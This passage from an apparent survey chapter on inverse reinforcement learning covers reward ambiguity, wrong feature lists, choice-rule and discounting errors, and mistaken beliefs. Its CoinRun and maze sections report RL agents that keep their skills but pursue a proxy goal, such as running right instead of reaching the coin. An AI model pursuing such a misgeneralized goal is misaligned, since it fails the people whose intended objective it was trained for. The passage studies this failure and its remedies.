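### CoinRun

CoinRun, a simple video game, is a well-known example of two features that coincide. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test whether agents trained on some levels could cope with new ones. The player starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to reach the only reward, a coin at the far right.

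Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the game to study what such agents learn to pursue. They trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

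This was ordinary reinforcement learning, so the agents received the true reward throughout training. Langosco and colleagues compare the result to the ambiguity that Amin and Singh described in IRL, because "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" fit the training levels equally well. An IRL observer watching a skilled player on those levels would be in a worse position, because they would see only the player's moves and not the rewards. If the features were the coin and the end of the level, the two would have a correlation of 1, and the observer could learn only the sum of their weights.

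Counting how often an agent gets the moved coin can be misleading, because the coin often lies on the agent's path. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), found that the standard agent got the coin in 59 percent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5 percent. It attributes the small difference to the standard agent's better skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right when it missed the coin.

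Langosco and colleagues also looked at which substitute goal their agent had learned. The agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level and did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. To test the actor, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and continued through it every time. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. The coin, the wall and the right-hand side coincided on every training level, so the data could not distinguish between them, and what each part of the agent learned depended on what was easiest for it to learn.

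In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Both choices were consistent with its training, and the preference for colour over shape came from the learning method.

### A few levels with moved coins

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin in a random place on some of the levels. When they moved the coin on just 2 percent of levels, the agents missed it much less often in the tests, and moving it on more levels reduced the misses further.

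The regression example suggests why so small a share can help. Levels where the coin is at the end can't show which of the two matters, however many there are. How well the two can be told apart depends on the number of levels where the coin is elsewhere, and 2 percent of 100,000 levels is 2,000. The comparison is loose, since a neural network doesn't fit two weights by regression.

The features seem to need more separation in some tasks than in others. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading coins over the last 20 percent of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues used a maze with cheese as the goal, and placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner. The agent kept treating the corner as the goal instead of the cheese until the region was quite large.

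These agents were small, each taking about 30 hours to train on one graphics processor, and the results show what can happen more than how often it happens in larger systems. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) examine the general conditions for it in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent that pursues the substitute goal can do badly on the true goal there. They scale rewards so that the total for any level lies between 0 and 1, and assume that training ends with a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible.

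A theorem shows that if at most a share ε of the training levels distinguish the intended goal from a substitute, training could stop at a policy that pursues the substitute perfectly. For example, if coins are moved on 1 percent of levels, an agent that ignores the moved coins loses at most 0.01 on average, which is too little to matter if ε is 0.02. The theorem shows only that training could produce such an agent, so it is compatible with the finding that moving coins on 2 percent of levels greatly improved the agents in practice.

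Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on levels chosen by an adversary, which searches for those where the agent's regret is largest. Regret is the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward. If the agent ignores the coin, its regret is largest on levels where the coin has been moved, so it trains on those levels until it stops ignoring the coin. They prove that in the ideal case, where training comes within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the agent is within ε of optimal on any mix of the available levels. In grid experiments, existing methods of this kind led to less goal misgeneralization than training on randomly drawn levels, but did not eliminate it.

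This remedy requires distinguishing levels for training and a correct reward on them, both of which Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume. An IRL observer with a log from a single environment has neither.

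## When the chosen features are wrong

An observer's list of features can leave out what the agent cares about. In the earlier example with food on square 1 and water on square 2, the observer assumed that only those squares could carry reward, and inferred a weight of −1 on food and 0 on water. They would conclude that the agent dislikes food, when it actually likes square 3 and doesn't care about food.

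The inferred reward is (−1, 0, 0, 0) and the true reward is (0, 0, 1, 0). Under both, square 3 is worth 1 more than square 1, and squares 2 and 4 are worth the same as each other. Every log from this ring is therefore equally likely under either reward, and a longer log only makes the observer more confident in the wrong one.

The mistake does harm when someone uses the inferred reward in another environment. Suppose a machine acts for the agent in the ring where standing still is possible, and starts on square 2. Under the inferred reward, the machine only has to avoid square 1, so it might stay on square 2 forever, and the agent would earn 0. Moving to square 3 and staying there would earn 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. Even a machine that copied the agent's old steps, without inferring any reward, would earn about 3.37.

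Removing the food from square 1 would expose the error. An agent that disliked food would then step either way from square 2 equally often, but the actual agent would still step to square 3 with probability 0.71. However, an observer who can only watch can't remove the food.

### Errors that a test of fit can catch

Some wrong lists do conflict with the data. If the observer allows reward only on squares 2 and 4, then squares 1 and 3 are both worth 0, and no weights can explain why the agent prefers one to the other. The observer therefore has to predict that the agent steps each way half the time from square 2. With 20 steps from the even squares, a standard test at the 5 percent level rejects this prediction if at least 15 of the steps lead to the same square, which happens in about 46 percent of logs. With 200 steps, the test almost always rejects it.

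Such a test can catch more when more of the policy is left over after the observer fits the weights. The ring agent's policy has four independent probabilities. Each quantity the weights must match uses up one, and the observer can use the rest as checks.

| Where the observer allows reward | Quantities fitted | Checks left | Does the policy fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
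| Squares 2 and 4 | 1 | 3 | No |
| Square 3 only | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| The anticlockwise step from each square | 4 | 0 | Yes |

Three of these lists fit perfectly, but only the "square 3 only" list can express the agent's real reward. The list of anticlockwise steps would fit any policy, so its good fit is not evidence for it.

The list with squares 1 and 2 has two checks left, but they only test whether the reward depends on the square alone. Any agent with such a reward passes both, whichever squares it likes. So the observer could learn from the checks that the agent cares about the step it takes, but not that the chosen squares are wrong.

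The theorem of Cao and colleagues, which Rolland and colleagues also use, implies that any wrong list of features goes unnoticed if it can express a reward that differs from the real one only by potential shaping. Holding back part of the log and predicting it from the rest doesn't reveal the error, because the false reward predicts new steps from the same ring as well as the true one does.

A failed test shows that something is wrong, but the fault may lie in the features, the temperature or the whole model of how the agent chooses. The fault may also be too small to matter. If an agent stepped to square 3 with probability 0.71 from square 2 and 0.70 from square 4, a log of 100,000 such steps would usually be enough to reject every reward that depends only on the square, even though such a reward could still predict the agent's behaviour well enough for most purposes.

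### Few features or many

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes a finite list of features as a truncation of the infinitely many forms a reward function can take. A longer list is less likely to leave out something important, but the observer then has to estimate more weights from the same log of behaviour.

Take the physicians from the earlier example, who choose between pairs of treatments whose risk and cost have a correlation of 0.9. Suppose that their true weights are −0.3 on risk and −0.1 on cost. An economist who lists only risk will blame it for part of the effect of cost, and on average will estimate

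−0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.39.

This systematic error of 0.09 is called bias, and more data doesn't reduce it. An economist who lists both features avoids this bias, but their estimates vary more from one sample to the next. The table shows the root mean square error in the weight on risk, which combines both kinds of error.

| Choices observed | Typical error, risk only | Typical error, risk and cost |
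|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 400 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

With up to about 2,100 choices, the incomplete list gives the better estimate. But that estimate's standard error doesn't include the bias. After 10,000 choices, the economist who listed only risk would typically report a 95 percent interval of about −0.43 to −0.35, which excludes the true weight.

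In the ring, an observer who uses only food and water as features gets a single wrong answer. Adding a feature for square 3 lets the list express the true reward, but the observer can then identify only the water weight. This leaves an unlimited range of answers that includes the right one, and more data from the ring can't narrow it.

Some researchers avoid listing features. In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) call weighted sums of hand-made features a very restrictive class of rewards, and use a neural network to infer a distribution over rewards instead. They accept that a simple linear model might give more insight while performing slightly worse. A more flexible reward model is also less likely to fail a test of fit, so the observer has to rely more on the prior to choose among the rewards that pass.

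### Choosing features after seeing the data

Many observers try several lists of features and keep the one that fits best. If they then compute the standard error as though they had chosen the list in advance, the result looks more certain than it is.

Suppose the economist has 400 choices and 20 candidate features, all uncorrelated, and the physicians care about none of them. Each estimated weight has a standard error of 0.10. The chance that at least one differs significantly from zero at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The largest estimate is typically about 0.21 in size, with a reported 95 percent interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. An economist who published only this result would appear to have found a real preference.

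The interval is correct for a feature chosen in advance. The economist instead picked this feature because its estimate was large, and with 20 chances, one estimate is likely to be large by luck.

A simple remedy is to choose the features using half of the data and estimate the weights using the other half. A useless feature then passes the test only 5 percent of the time, but the standard error rises from 0.10 to 0.14 because only 200 choices are left for the estimate. Splitting the data removes only the effect of luck. In the ring, squares 1 and 2 would still fit both halves of the log equally well.

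### Features built from demonstrations

An algorithm can also search for features. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) describes a method that starts from a large collection of simple components, joins those relevant to the demonstrations with logical "and", and uses the combinations as features of the reward. A combination might be "in the right-hand lane and driving fast".

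They tested this on a simulated highway with two experts, a lawful driver who didn't speed in the right-hand lane and an outlaw who didn't speed near police cars. The next table gives results for the lawful driver. Maximum margin planning and Abbeel and Ng's method put weights on the supplied features, many of which were irrelevant. Boosting adds features made from the supplied ones but has no step for discarding irrelevant ones.

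| Method | Mispredictions | Distance from the expert's feature totals | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| Levine and colleagues | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| Boosting, starting from one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Boosting, starting from all features | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |
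| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

Adding features without discarding any was no better than using the supplied list unchanged. Boosting improved when it started from a single speed feature, but Levine and colleagues chose that feature because they knew it was relevant, which an observer in the field might not know.

Boosting from the speed feature came within about one percentage point of Levine and colleagues' method in average accuracy, but its policies broke the rules that defined the two experts. The lawful policy sometimes sped in the right-hand lane, and the outlaw policy often sped near police cars. An observer who checks only average accuracy could miss a wrong feature that matters in just a few situations.

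The later paper *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) lets the reward be a nonlinear function of the features and estimates how relevant each feature is to the expert's policy. Both methods infer relevance from the demonstrations, which in the ring can't show whether square 1 or square 3 is the relevant one.

### Features taught by people

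If the agent is a person willing to help, they can teach the missing feature directly. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) study a robot arm that carries a cup across a table. When the arm passes over a laptop, the person pushes the arm away. If the robot's features don't include distance from the laptop, no weighting of them can explain the push.

The robot detects this by estimating how well its features explain the person's behaviour. It assumes that the person chooses a movement with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), and estimates β together with the weights. If β is low, the person looks almost random under every set of weights, and the robot asks for help. This is a test of fit, so it has the same limits as the tests above. A clumsy push could also lower β, and in the ring, the false list of food and water would not lower it at all.

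The person teaches the feature by guiding the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from above the laptop to a comfortable distance away. A neural network learns to give each state a higher value than later states in the same movement. A movement with 39 states, the average length in the experiments, provides 741 such comparisons.

Bobu and colleagues compared this method with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. In three tasks, each with one missing feature, they gave the method up to ten guided movements and the network up to ten demonstrations. The taught features led to more accurate rewards at every amount of data. The method's error kept falling with more guided movements, while the network's error did not fall as steadily with more demonstrations.

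Twelve people also taught three features in a simulator, using ten guided movements per feature. Their features were far better than random ones and not significantly worse than those taught by experts, though a study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference. Rewards built on these features were still more accurate than those learned from expert demonstrations on the real robot.

All 12 participants had technical backgrounds, and Bobu and colleagues told them which features to teach. The study therefore doesn't show whether people can recognise for themselves which features a robot is missing. The researchers also still chose some of the network's inputs by hand. The network had trouble learning from positions and orientations together, because they were correlated in the data, so the researchers gave it only one of the two for each feature.

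### Priors from related tasks

An observer can use other agents' rewards to guess what this agent wants. Suppose the observer knows the rewards of 100 earlier agents in similar rings. Ninety had a reward of 1 on one square and 0 on the rest, and ten had −1 on one square and 0 on the rest. In both groups, the nonzero squares were spread evenly around the ring. After unlimited data from the present ring, two such rewards remain possible, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0, 0). If the present agent resembles the earlier ones, the observer should be 90 percent sure that it likes square 3. If it comes from a group in which most agents dislike one square, the observer will probably be wrong, and more data from this ring won't correct the mistake.

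Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, develop a method for observers who have demonstrations and known rewards from several earlier tasks. They have in mind a hospital where clinicians' notes state the aim of each treatment, and a new clinician whose aims are unknown. Their method estimates how likely an action is under a candidate reward R by looking up what earlier agents did:

P(s, a | R) ≈ Σ K(s, a; sⱼ, aⱼ) K′(R; Rⱼ) / Σ K′(R; Rⱼ), summed over the earlier records j.

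K is larger when the recorded state and action are closer to s and a, and K′ is larger when the reward in that record is closer to R. This also saves computing time, because the observer doesn't have to work out a new policy for each candidate reward.

The experiments illustrate how much a short list of features can help. In a five-by-five grid with a separate reward for each square, the method found the right goal but gave several other squares the wrong reward. In a ten-by-ten grid, Mandyam and colleagues replaced the 100 separate rewards with weights on two features (the agent's coordinates) and recovered the relative size and sign of both weights.

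They also tested the method on a simulator of sepsis treatment. A neural network compressed 46 measurements of the patient and the treatment given into three features. The observer had demonstrations from four tasks with known rewards and some from a fifth whose reward was unknown. They scored each method by the long-run reward lost by acting on the reward it inferred. In four versions of the test with fewer than 1,000 samples from the new task, their method matched or beat Chan and van der Schaar's, even when the latter used a prior fitted to the earlier tasks.

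The experiment doesn't test what happens when the features are wrong, because Mandyam and colleagues trained the network first and then defined the true reward as a weighted sum of its three outputs. The features were therefore certain to include everything the simulated expert cared about. The researchers acknowledge that less representative features need further study.

They also prove that, as both sets of data grow, the method settles on the rewards that produce the agent's behaviour, provided the earlier tasks cover the range of possible rewards well enough. This guarantee doesn't distinguish between rewards that produce the same behaviour, so it wouldn't help an observer choose between square 1 and square 3.

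### Language models as a source of features

Researchers now also use pretrained language models to supply or select features. The 2025 study by Bou and colleagues, described earlier, used a language model's internal representation of text as its features. This gives thousands of features that nobody has to name, but a weight on an unnamed feature is hard to interpret.

Another approach is to ask a language model which named features are relevant. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, do this for a robot that learns to carry coffee past a laptop, a person and several irrelevant objects. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labels each candidate feature as relevant or irrelevant, and the robot ignores those labelled irrelevant.

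The robot then looks for relevant features that the demonstrator neglected. In its model, behaviour depends on each feature's weight multiplied by the demonstrator's attention to it. If the product is zero, the demonstrator may not care about the feature or may not have been paying attention to it, and the demonstrations can't distinguish the two. The robot compares how much a feature varies between demonstrations with how much it varies between those of simulated demonstrators who do or don't attend to it. High variation suggests neglect. This comparison doesn't help when the environment fixes the feature, as when the ring fixes the number of red squares the agent visits.

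When the robot infers that a person may have neglected a feature, it names the feature and asks for more demonstrations. In a study, 12 people each received three kinds of request. The score of the learned reward rose by 0.021 when the robot explained which feature seemed neglected, fell by 0.018 when it asked without explanation, and fell by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned. Much of this difference came from the analysis, because the algorithm assumed that people had attended to the neglected feature after an explanation but not after the other two kinds of request. When Merker and colleagues made the same assumption for all three, the differences were no longer significant.

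A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), turns these judgements into a prior. The prior keeps what the demonstrations showed about well-covered features, is flat for neglected ones, and is concentrated near zero for features that a language model labels irrelevant. The robot then shows the person pairs of movements and asks which they prefer, choosing the pairs that should reduce its uncertainty most.

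In simulation, this prior beat the standard method by 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gain was 30.8 percent, after four questions. A prior using only the language model's judgements also beat the standard method, but by less. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features.

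Mistakes in the diagnosis made the prior worse. When the robot wrongly classed a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discarded good evidence and reset that feature's weight to zero. It then did worse than a robot with the correct diagnosis until the person's answers made up for the lost evidence. The robot also kept full confidence in its weights for the features it classed as well covered, although it had inferred both the classification and the weights from the same demonstrations.

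The features a language model labels relevant may not be the ones a particular person cares about. In the earlier study, the model was prompted to judge what a typical human would consider necessary, and to label a feature irrelevant if its effect was unclear. That rule would exclude an unusual preference, such as not wanting coffee carried over the cutlery. The simulated people in both studies gave the irrelevant objects a true weight of zero, so the experiments don't show how well either method handles such a preference.

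## Assumptions about how the agent chooses

Even with the right features, the observer can infer the wrong reward if they are wrong about how the agent turns rewards into choices. So far they have known that rule. In the ring, with a reward for each square, the agent's odds of stepping from square 2 to square 3 rather than square 1 satisfy

log(odds) = γ × (r₃ − r₁)/λ.

The observed 0.71 makes the left side 0.9. An observer who knows neither the discount factor γ nor the temperature λ learns only the value of this combination. As shown earlier, the reward difference is 1 at temperature 1 but 2 at temperature 2. If the agent discounts by 0.5 at temperature 1, the difference is 1.8.

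Multiplying the temperature and all the rewards by the same number leaves a soft-optimal agent's choices unchanged in every environment. An observer who has the scale wrong can therefore still predict the agent and find the best policy for it, but can't tell whether reaching square 3 would be worth a penalty of 1.5 to the agent.

The agent might also seek the worst outcomes. Suppose its reward is (0, 0, −1, 0), and it applies the usual exponential formula in reverse, favouring actions with low long-run value. It also steps to square 3 with probability 0.71. A helper who mistook it for an ordinary agent would put it on square 3, the worst square for it.

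### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Few people would take the last explanation seriously. But in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that the data give no reason to reject it, even for an observer who prefers simple explanations. Their argument has five steps.

1. An agent consists of a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into policies. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the whole policy and the environment, but neither the planner nor the reward.

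2. Every reward fits every policy. For any reward, there is a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour.

3. Some of the simplest pairs are useless. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits also generates the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three pairs come close to this minimum. One combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that looks only at the next reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does. The third reverses both parts of the second.

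4. Reversing any pair costs almost nothing. If a planner and a reward fit, so do the planner that pursues the opposite of what it is given and the opposite reward. The program needs only two extra minus signs.

5. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the useless ones. It has to specify how biased the agent is in every situation, for example why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

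If all five steps hold, a preference for simplicity favours the useless pairs over the reasonable one and can't distinguish the reasonable one from its reverse. Choosing the wrong pair can lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Everitt and co-authors, which implies that whatever a machine does for the agent, under some possible reward its loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

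The fifth step is a conjecture, based on the fact that judgements of rationality differ between cultures, between people and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple method for making them. The third step doesn't depend on this conjecture. Even if the shortest program for the agent's behaviour works by planning towards a goal, the observer can call the whole program a planner and set the reward to zero.

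A more technical objection is that program length depends on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the reasonable pair could have the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They also treat small differences in length as negligible. Yet if each extra bit halves a pair's probability, a difference of ten bits makes one pair about a thousand times as likely as another. Such a prior could favour the reasonable pair over its reverse, but the proof doesn't establish which of the two has the shorter program.

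Counting computing time as well as program length doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would rule out the three useless pairs, but an observer could build other useless pairs that meet the requirement.

### Normative assumptions and other data

People judge one another's preferences every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions because observation alone can't supply them. One example is soft-optimality. A weaker assumption is that the agent does better than chance at getting what it wants. In the ring, this weaker assumption is enough to show that square 3 is better than square 1, though not by how much.

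The observer can also use tasks with a partly known reward, like those described earlier. Suppose the observer adds a bonus of 0.5 to square 1. The next table shows how explanations that fit the original ring equally well now make different predictions.

| Explanation | r₃ − r₁ before the bonus | Chance of stepping to 3 before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks high reward, temperature 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
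| Seeks high reward, temperature 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Seeks low reward, temperature 1 | −1 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Ignores reward | Anything | 0.71 | 0.71 |

This test works only if the bonus is worth 0.5 to the agent. If it is instead a penalty of 0.5, the agent that seeks low reward also steps to square 3 with probability 0.61, so the observer has to assume that the agent welcomes the bonus. This is also a normative assumption, though often an easy one to accept.

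An observer can use the same idea to learn an agent's biases across tasks. The observer infers the planner from tasks with known rewards, then uses that planner to infer the reward in a new task, assuming that the biases carry over. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and co-authors tested a method in 2019 that learns the planner and the reward in separate steps, and found significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a related method that starts from a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour. They consider it a promising first attempt.

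How an agent reaches its decisions is also evidence about its reward. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that loses only if Bob has two particular cards. She calls his bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and judge from his confidence that he has those two cards. Both explanations fit the call, but they involve opposite rewards. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. The observer would still have to know what the program's variables represent, which is much harder to establish for a brain.

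Asking the agent what it values also provides evidence, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as minor as the order of the questions.

### Which errors are harmless

In practice, observers choose a model of behaviour and accept that it is partly wrong. Skalse and Abate work out which errors in the standard models still allow an observer to infer a reward that ranks all policies correctly, or at least identifies the best ones.

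| What the observer gets wrong | Effect on the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| The temperature of a Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal agent | All policies stay in the right order |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality, but the agent only takes its best actions most often | The best policies are right, the order of the others may not be |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality, but the agent sometimes favours a worse action | The best policies can be wrong |
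| Assumes optimality, but the agent follows any other rule | The best policies can be wrong |
| The discount factor or the transition probabilities | The best policies can be wrong |

The second row covers many kinds of agent, including one that takes the best action 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random. The agent must have a positive probability of taking each action, and actions tied for best must be equally likely.

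A soft-optimal agent can fall into the third row. Suppose one road leads to a single option with a reward of 1, and another leads to ten options with a reward of 0 each, with no discounting and a temperature of 1. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes the first road 73 percent of the time, but a soft-optimal agent takes the second road 79 percent of the time, because the entropy bonus makes a choice of ten options worth log 10, or about 2.3. An observer who assumes this agent is Boltzmann-rational would conclude that the second place offers 1.3 more reward than the first, when it offers 1 less.

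Errors in the discount factor are harmful because potential shaping cancels only at the discount factor used to calculate it. Suppose the ring agent discounts by 0.9 but the observer believes it discounts by 0.5. The reward with v = 0 fits the policy at any discount factor. At 0.5, the observer can add 3 to both steps out of square 1 and subtract 1.5 from both steps into it, and the reward still fits perfectly. But if a machine then plans for the agent with the correct factor of 0.9, these changes subtract 1.5 when the agent enters square 1 and add 3, discounted to 2.7, when it leaves one turn later. The net gain of 1.2 exceeds the 0.9 advantage of stepping to square 3, so the machine sends the agent to square 1.

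Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen however small the error is, but their result depends on placing no limit on the size of the rewards. If the observer believed the discount factor was 0.89, they would have to add more than 90 to the rewards for the steps out of square 1 to make the same mistake. An observer who limits rewards to a plausible range is much less vulnerable to small errors.

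A state-only reward also limits the error from a wrong discount factor in the ring, where only the estimated difference changes. It doesn't limit the error when rewards arrive after different delays. If an agent is indifferent between a reward now and another in ten turns, the later reward must be 2.87 times as large at a discount factor of 0.9, but only 1.67 times as large at 0.95.

Errors in the transition probabilities follow the same pattern. If one step in ten slips and the observer doesn't know it, they see the agent choose square 3 with probability 0.67 and estimate a difference of 0.8 instead of 1. The error can be arbitrarily large if the observer lets the reward depend on the landing square. For such rewards, Skalse and Abate also prove that transfer to a new environment can fail badly even if the transition probabilities differ in only one state.

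These worst-case results don't show how often an ordinary algorithm would make such mistakes. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and co-authors (2021) in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a better model reduced them.

### Discounting that changes with time

So far we have assumed exponential discounting, in which each extra turn of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. In this model, a reward t turns away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its value, so the first few turns of delay reduce the value by the largest proportion.

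*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person with k = 1 who is deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and the benefit afterwards 30. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home for 0. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person would rather go home.

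The same reward can therefore lead to three kinds of behaviour. A resolute agent joins and exercises, as it originally planned. A naive agent joins and then goes home, because it didn't foresee its change of mind. A sophisticated agent foresees this change and never joins. An observer who saw the naive agent and assumed it was optimal with exponential discounting would conclude that, for the agent, paying for a gym membership and then going home is no worse than going home for free.

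Knowing an agent's type and how it discounts still doesn't determine its reward. Skalse and Abate define soft versions of all three types, which take better actions more often. For the naive and sophisticated types, they prove that even unlimited data leave one number per state undetermined, as with exponential discounting. The next table gives two rewards for the gym, and each of the three types behaves the same under both.

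| Step | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Join | −1 | 14 |
| Go home without joining | 0 | 0 |
| Exercise | −16 | −46 |
| Go home after joining | 0 | −30 |
| Enjoy the benefit | 30 | 30 |

Suppose an adviser regards the change of mind as a mistake and wants to plan for this person with a steady discount factor of 0.9. The adviser can't tell from the person's behaviour which plan is right, because that depends on which reward the person has. Under the first reward, joining and exercising is best, with a value of 8.9. Under the second, the same plan is worth −3.1 and the person should stay at home.

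Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in almost every environment where tasks end after a limited number of steps. In these environments, it arises whenever the agent can affect which state comes next and the observed and intended discounting treat a one-turn delay differently. The problem comes from using the reward with a form of discounting other than the agent's own, so it isn't limited to hyperbolic discounting and can also occur with two different exponential discount factors. An adviser who kept the agent's own discounting and knew its type would make the same recommendation under either reward. The paper leaves open what happens when the observer assumes the wrong form of discounting.

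### Mistaken beliefs

Agents choose by what they believe their actions will do, which may differ from what the actions really do. In the ring, suppose the agent believes that a share q of its steps go the wrong way. Then

log(odds) = γ × (1 − 2q) × (r₃ − r₁)/λ.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the observed 0.71 fits an agent that believes its steps always succeed and has a reward difference of 1. It also fits an agent that wrongly believes one step in four fails and has a reward difference of 2, and an agent that believes its controls are reversed and prefers square 1 by a reward of 1.

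An agent that sees the results of its actions would soon correct such beliefs, but many decisions give little feedback. Suppose a physician will spend up to 100 on a test for a rare condition, and the test's only benefit is to avoid missing a case. If the physician thinks one patient in 50 has the condition, they value avoiding a missed case at 5,000. If they think one in 200 has it, they value it at 20,000. Suppose the true rate is one in 200. An observer who assumes the physician knows this will infer 20,000 in both cases, and so may mistake an exaggerated fear of the condition for a strong dislike of missing it. This matters to a hospital that wants fewer tests, because better information would change the physician's behaviour only in the first case.

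Rawat and Rust treat behaviour as the result of three unknowns: the reward, the discount factor and the agent's beliefs about transitions. They count 37 unknown numbers in the ring, but the policy provides only four numbers from which to infer them. Economists usually close most of this gap by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate the beliefs from the same log as everything else. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and point out that IRL methods that never estimate the transition probabilities still rely on it.

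If the observer knows the reward, they can infer the agent's beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Anderson and co-authors of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win. The researchers used where the players aimed their serves to infer what the players believed about their chances with each kind of serve, and attributed their poor choices to distorted beliefs. This conclusion also depends on assuming that the players plan well, since a player with accurate beliefs who plans badly might make similar choices. Rawat and Rust say there has been little work on telling these two explanations apart.

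### Where a second environment helps

A second environment can resolve some of these uncertainties if the agent's reward and way of choosing stay the same.

| Unknown | Does a second environment help? |
|---|---|
| Temperature against reward size | No, unless some of the reward is known |
| Seeking high or low reward | No |
| Planner against reward in general | Not reliably |
| Discount factor | Often |
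| Choice rule, among a few candidates | Often |
| Reward under known hyperbolic discounting | Sometimes |
| Beliefs against preferences | Only with information about the beliefs |

The first two fail because both explanations predict the same behaviour everywhere. The third fails because a planner can be any rule, including one that treats each environment differently.

The discount factor is easier to infer, because environments differ in how long rewards take to arrive. In the original ring, a discount factor of 0.9 with a reward difference of 1 fits the behaviour as well as a discount factor of 0.5 with a reward difference of 1.8. If the agent can stand still and only square 3 carries reward, it steps from square 2 to square 3 with probability 0.62 under the first pair of values and 0.58 under the second. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and co-authors that observing experts with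 different planning horizons can identify both the rewards and the discount factors.

A second environment can also show that the observer assumed the wrong choice rule. If nine of the ten options on the second road are removed, the soft-optimal agent takes that road only 27 percent of the time, while the observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality still predicts 79 percent. In the gym example, suppose half of those who pay to join are turned away and go home with nothing. A naive agent would then value joining at 0 under the first reward and at 7.5 under the second, so an observer could tell the two rewards apart from its behaviour.

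Beliefs are harder to deal with, because the observer also doesn't know what the agent believes about the new environment. Changing the agent's beliefs can help more than changing its environment. If the ring agent has a difference of 2 and expected one step in four to fail, convincing it that its steps never fail will raise its chance of choosing square 3 from 0.71 to 0.86. If it has a difference of 1 and already trusted its steps, its behaviour won't change.
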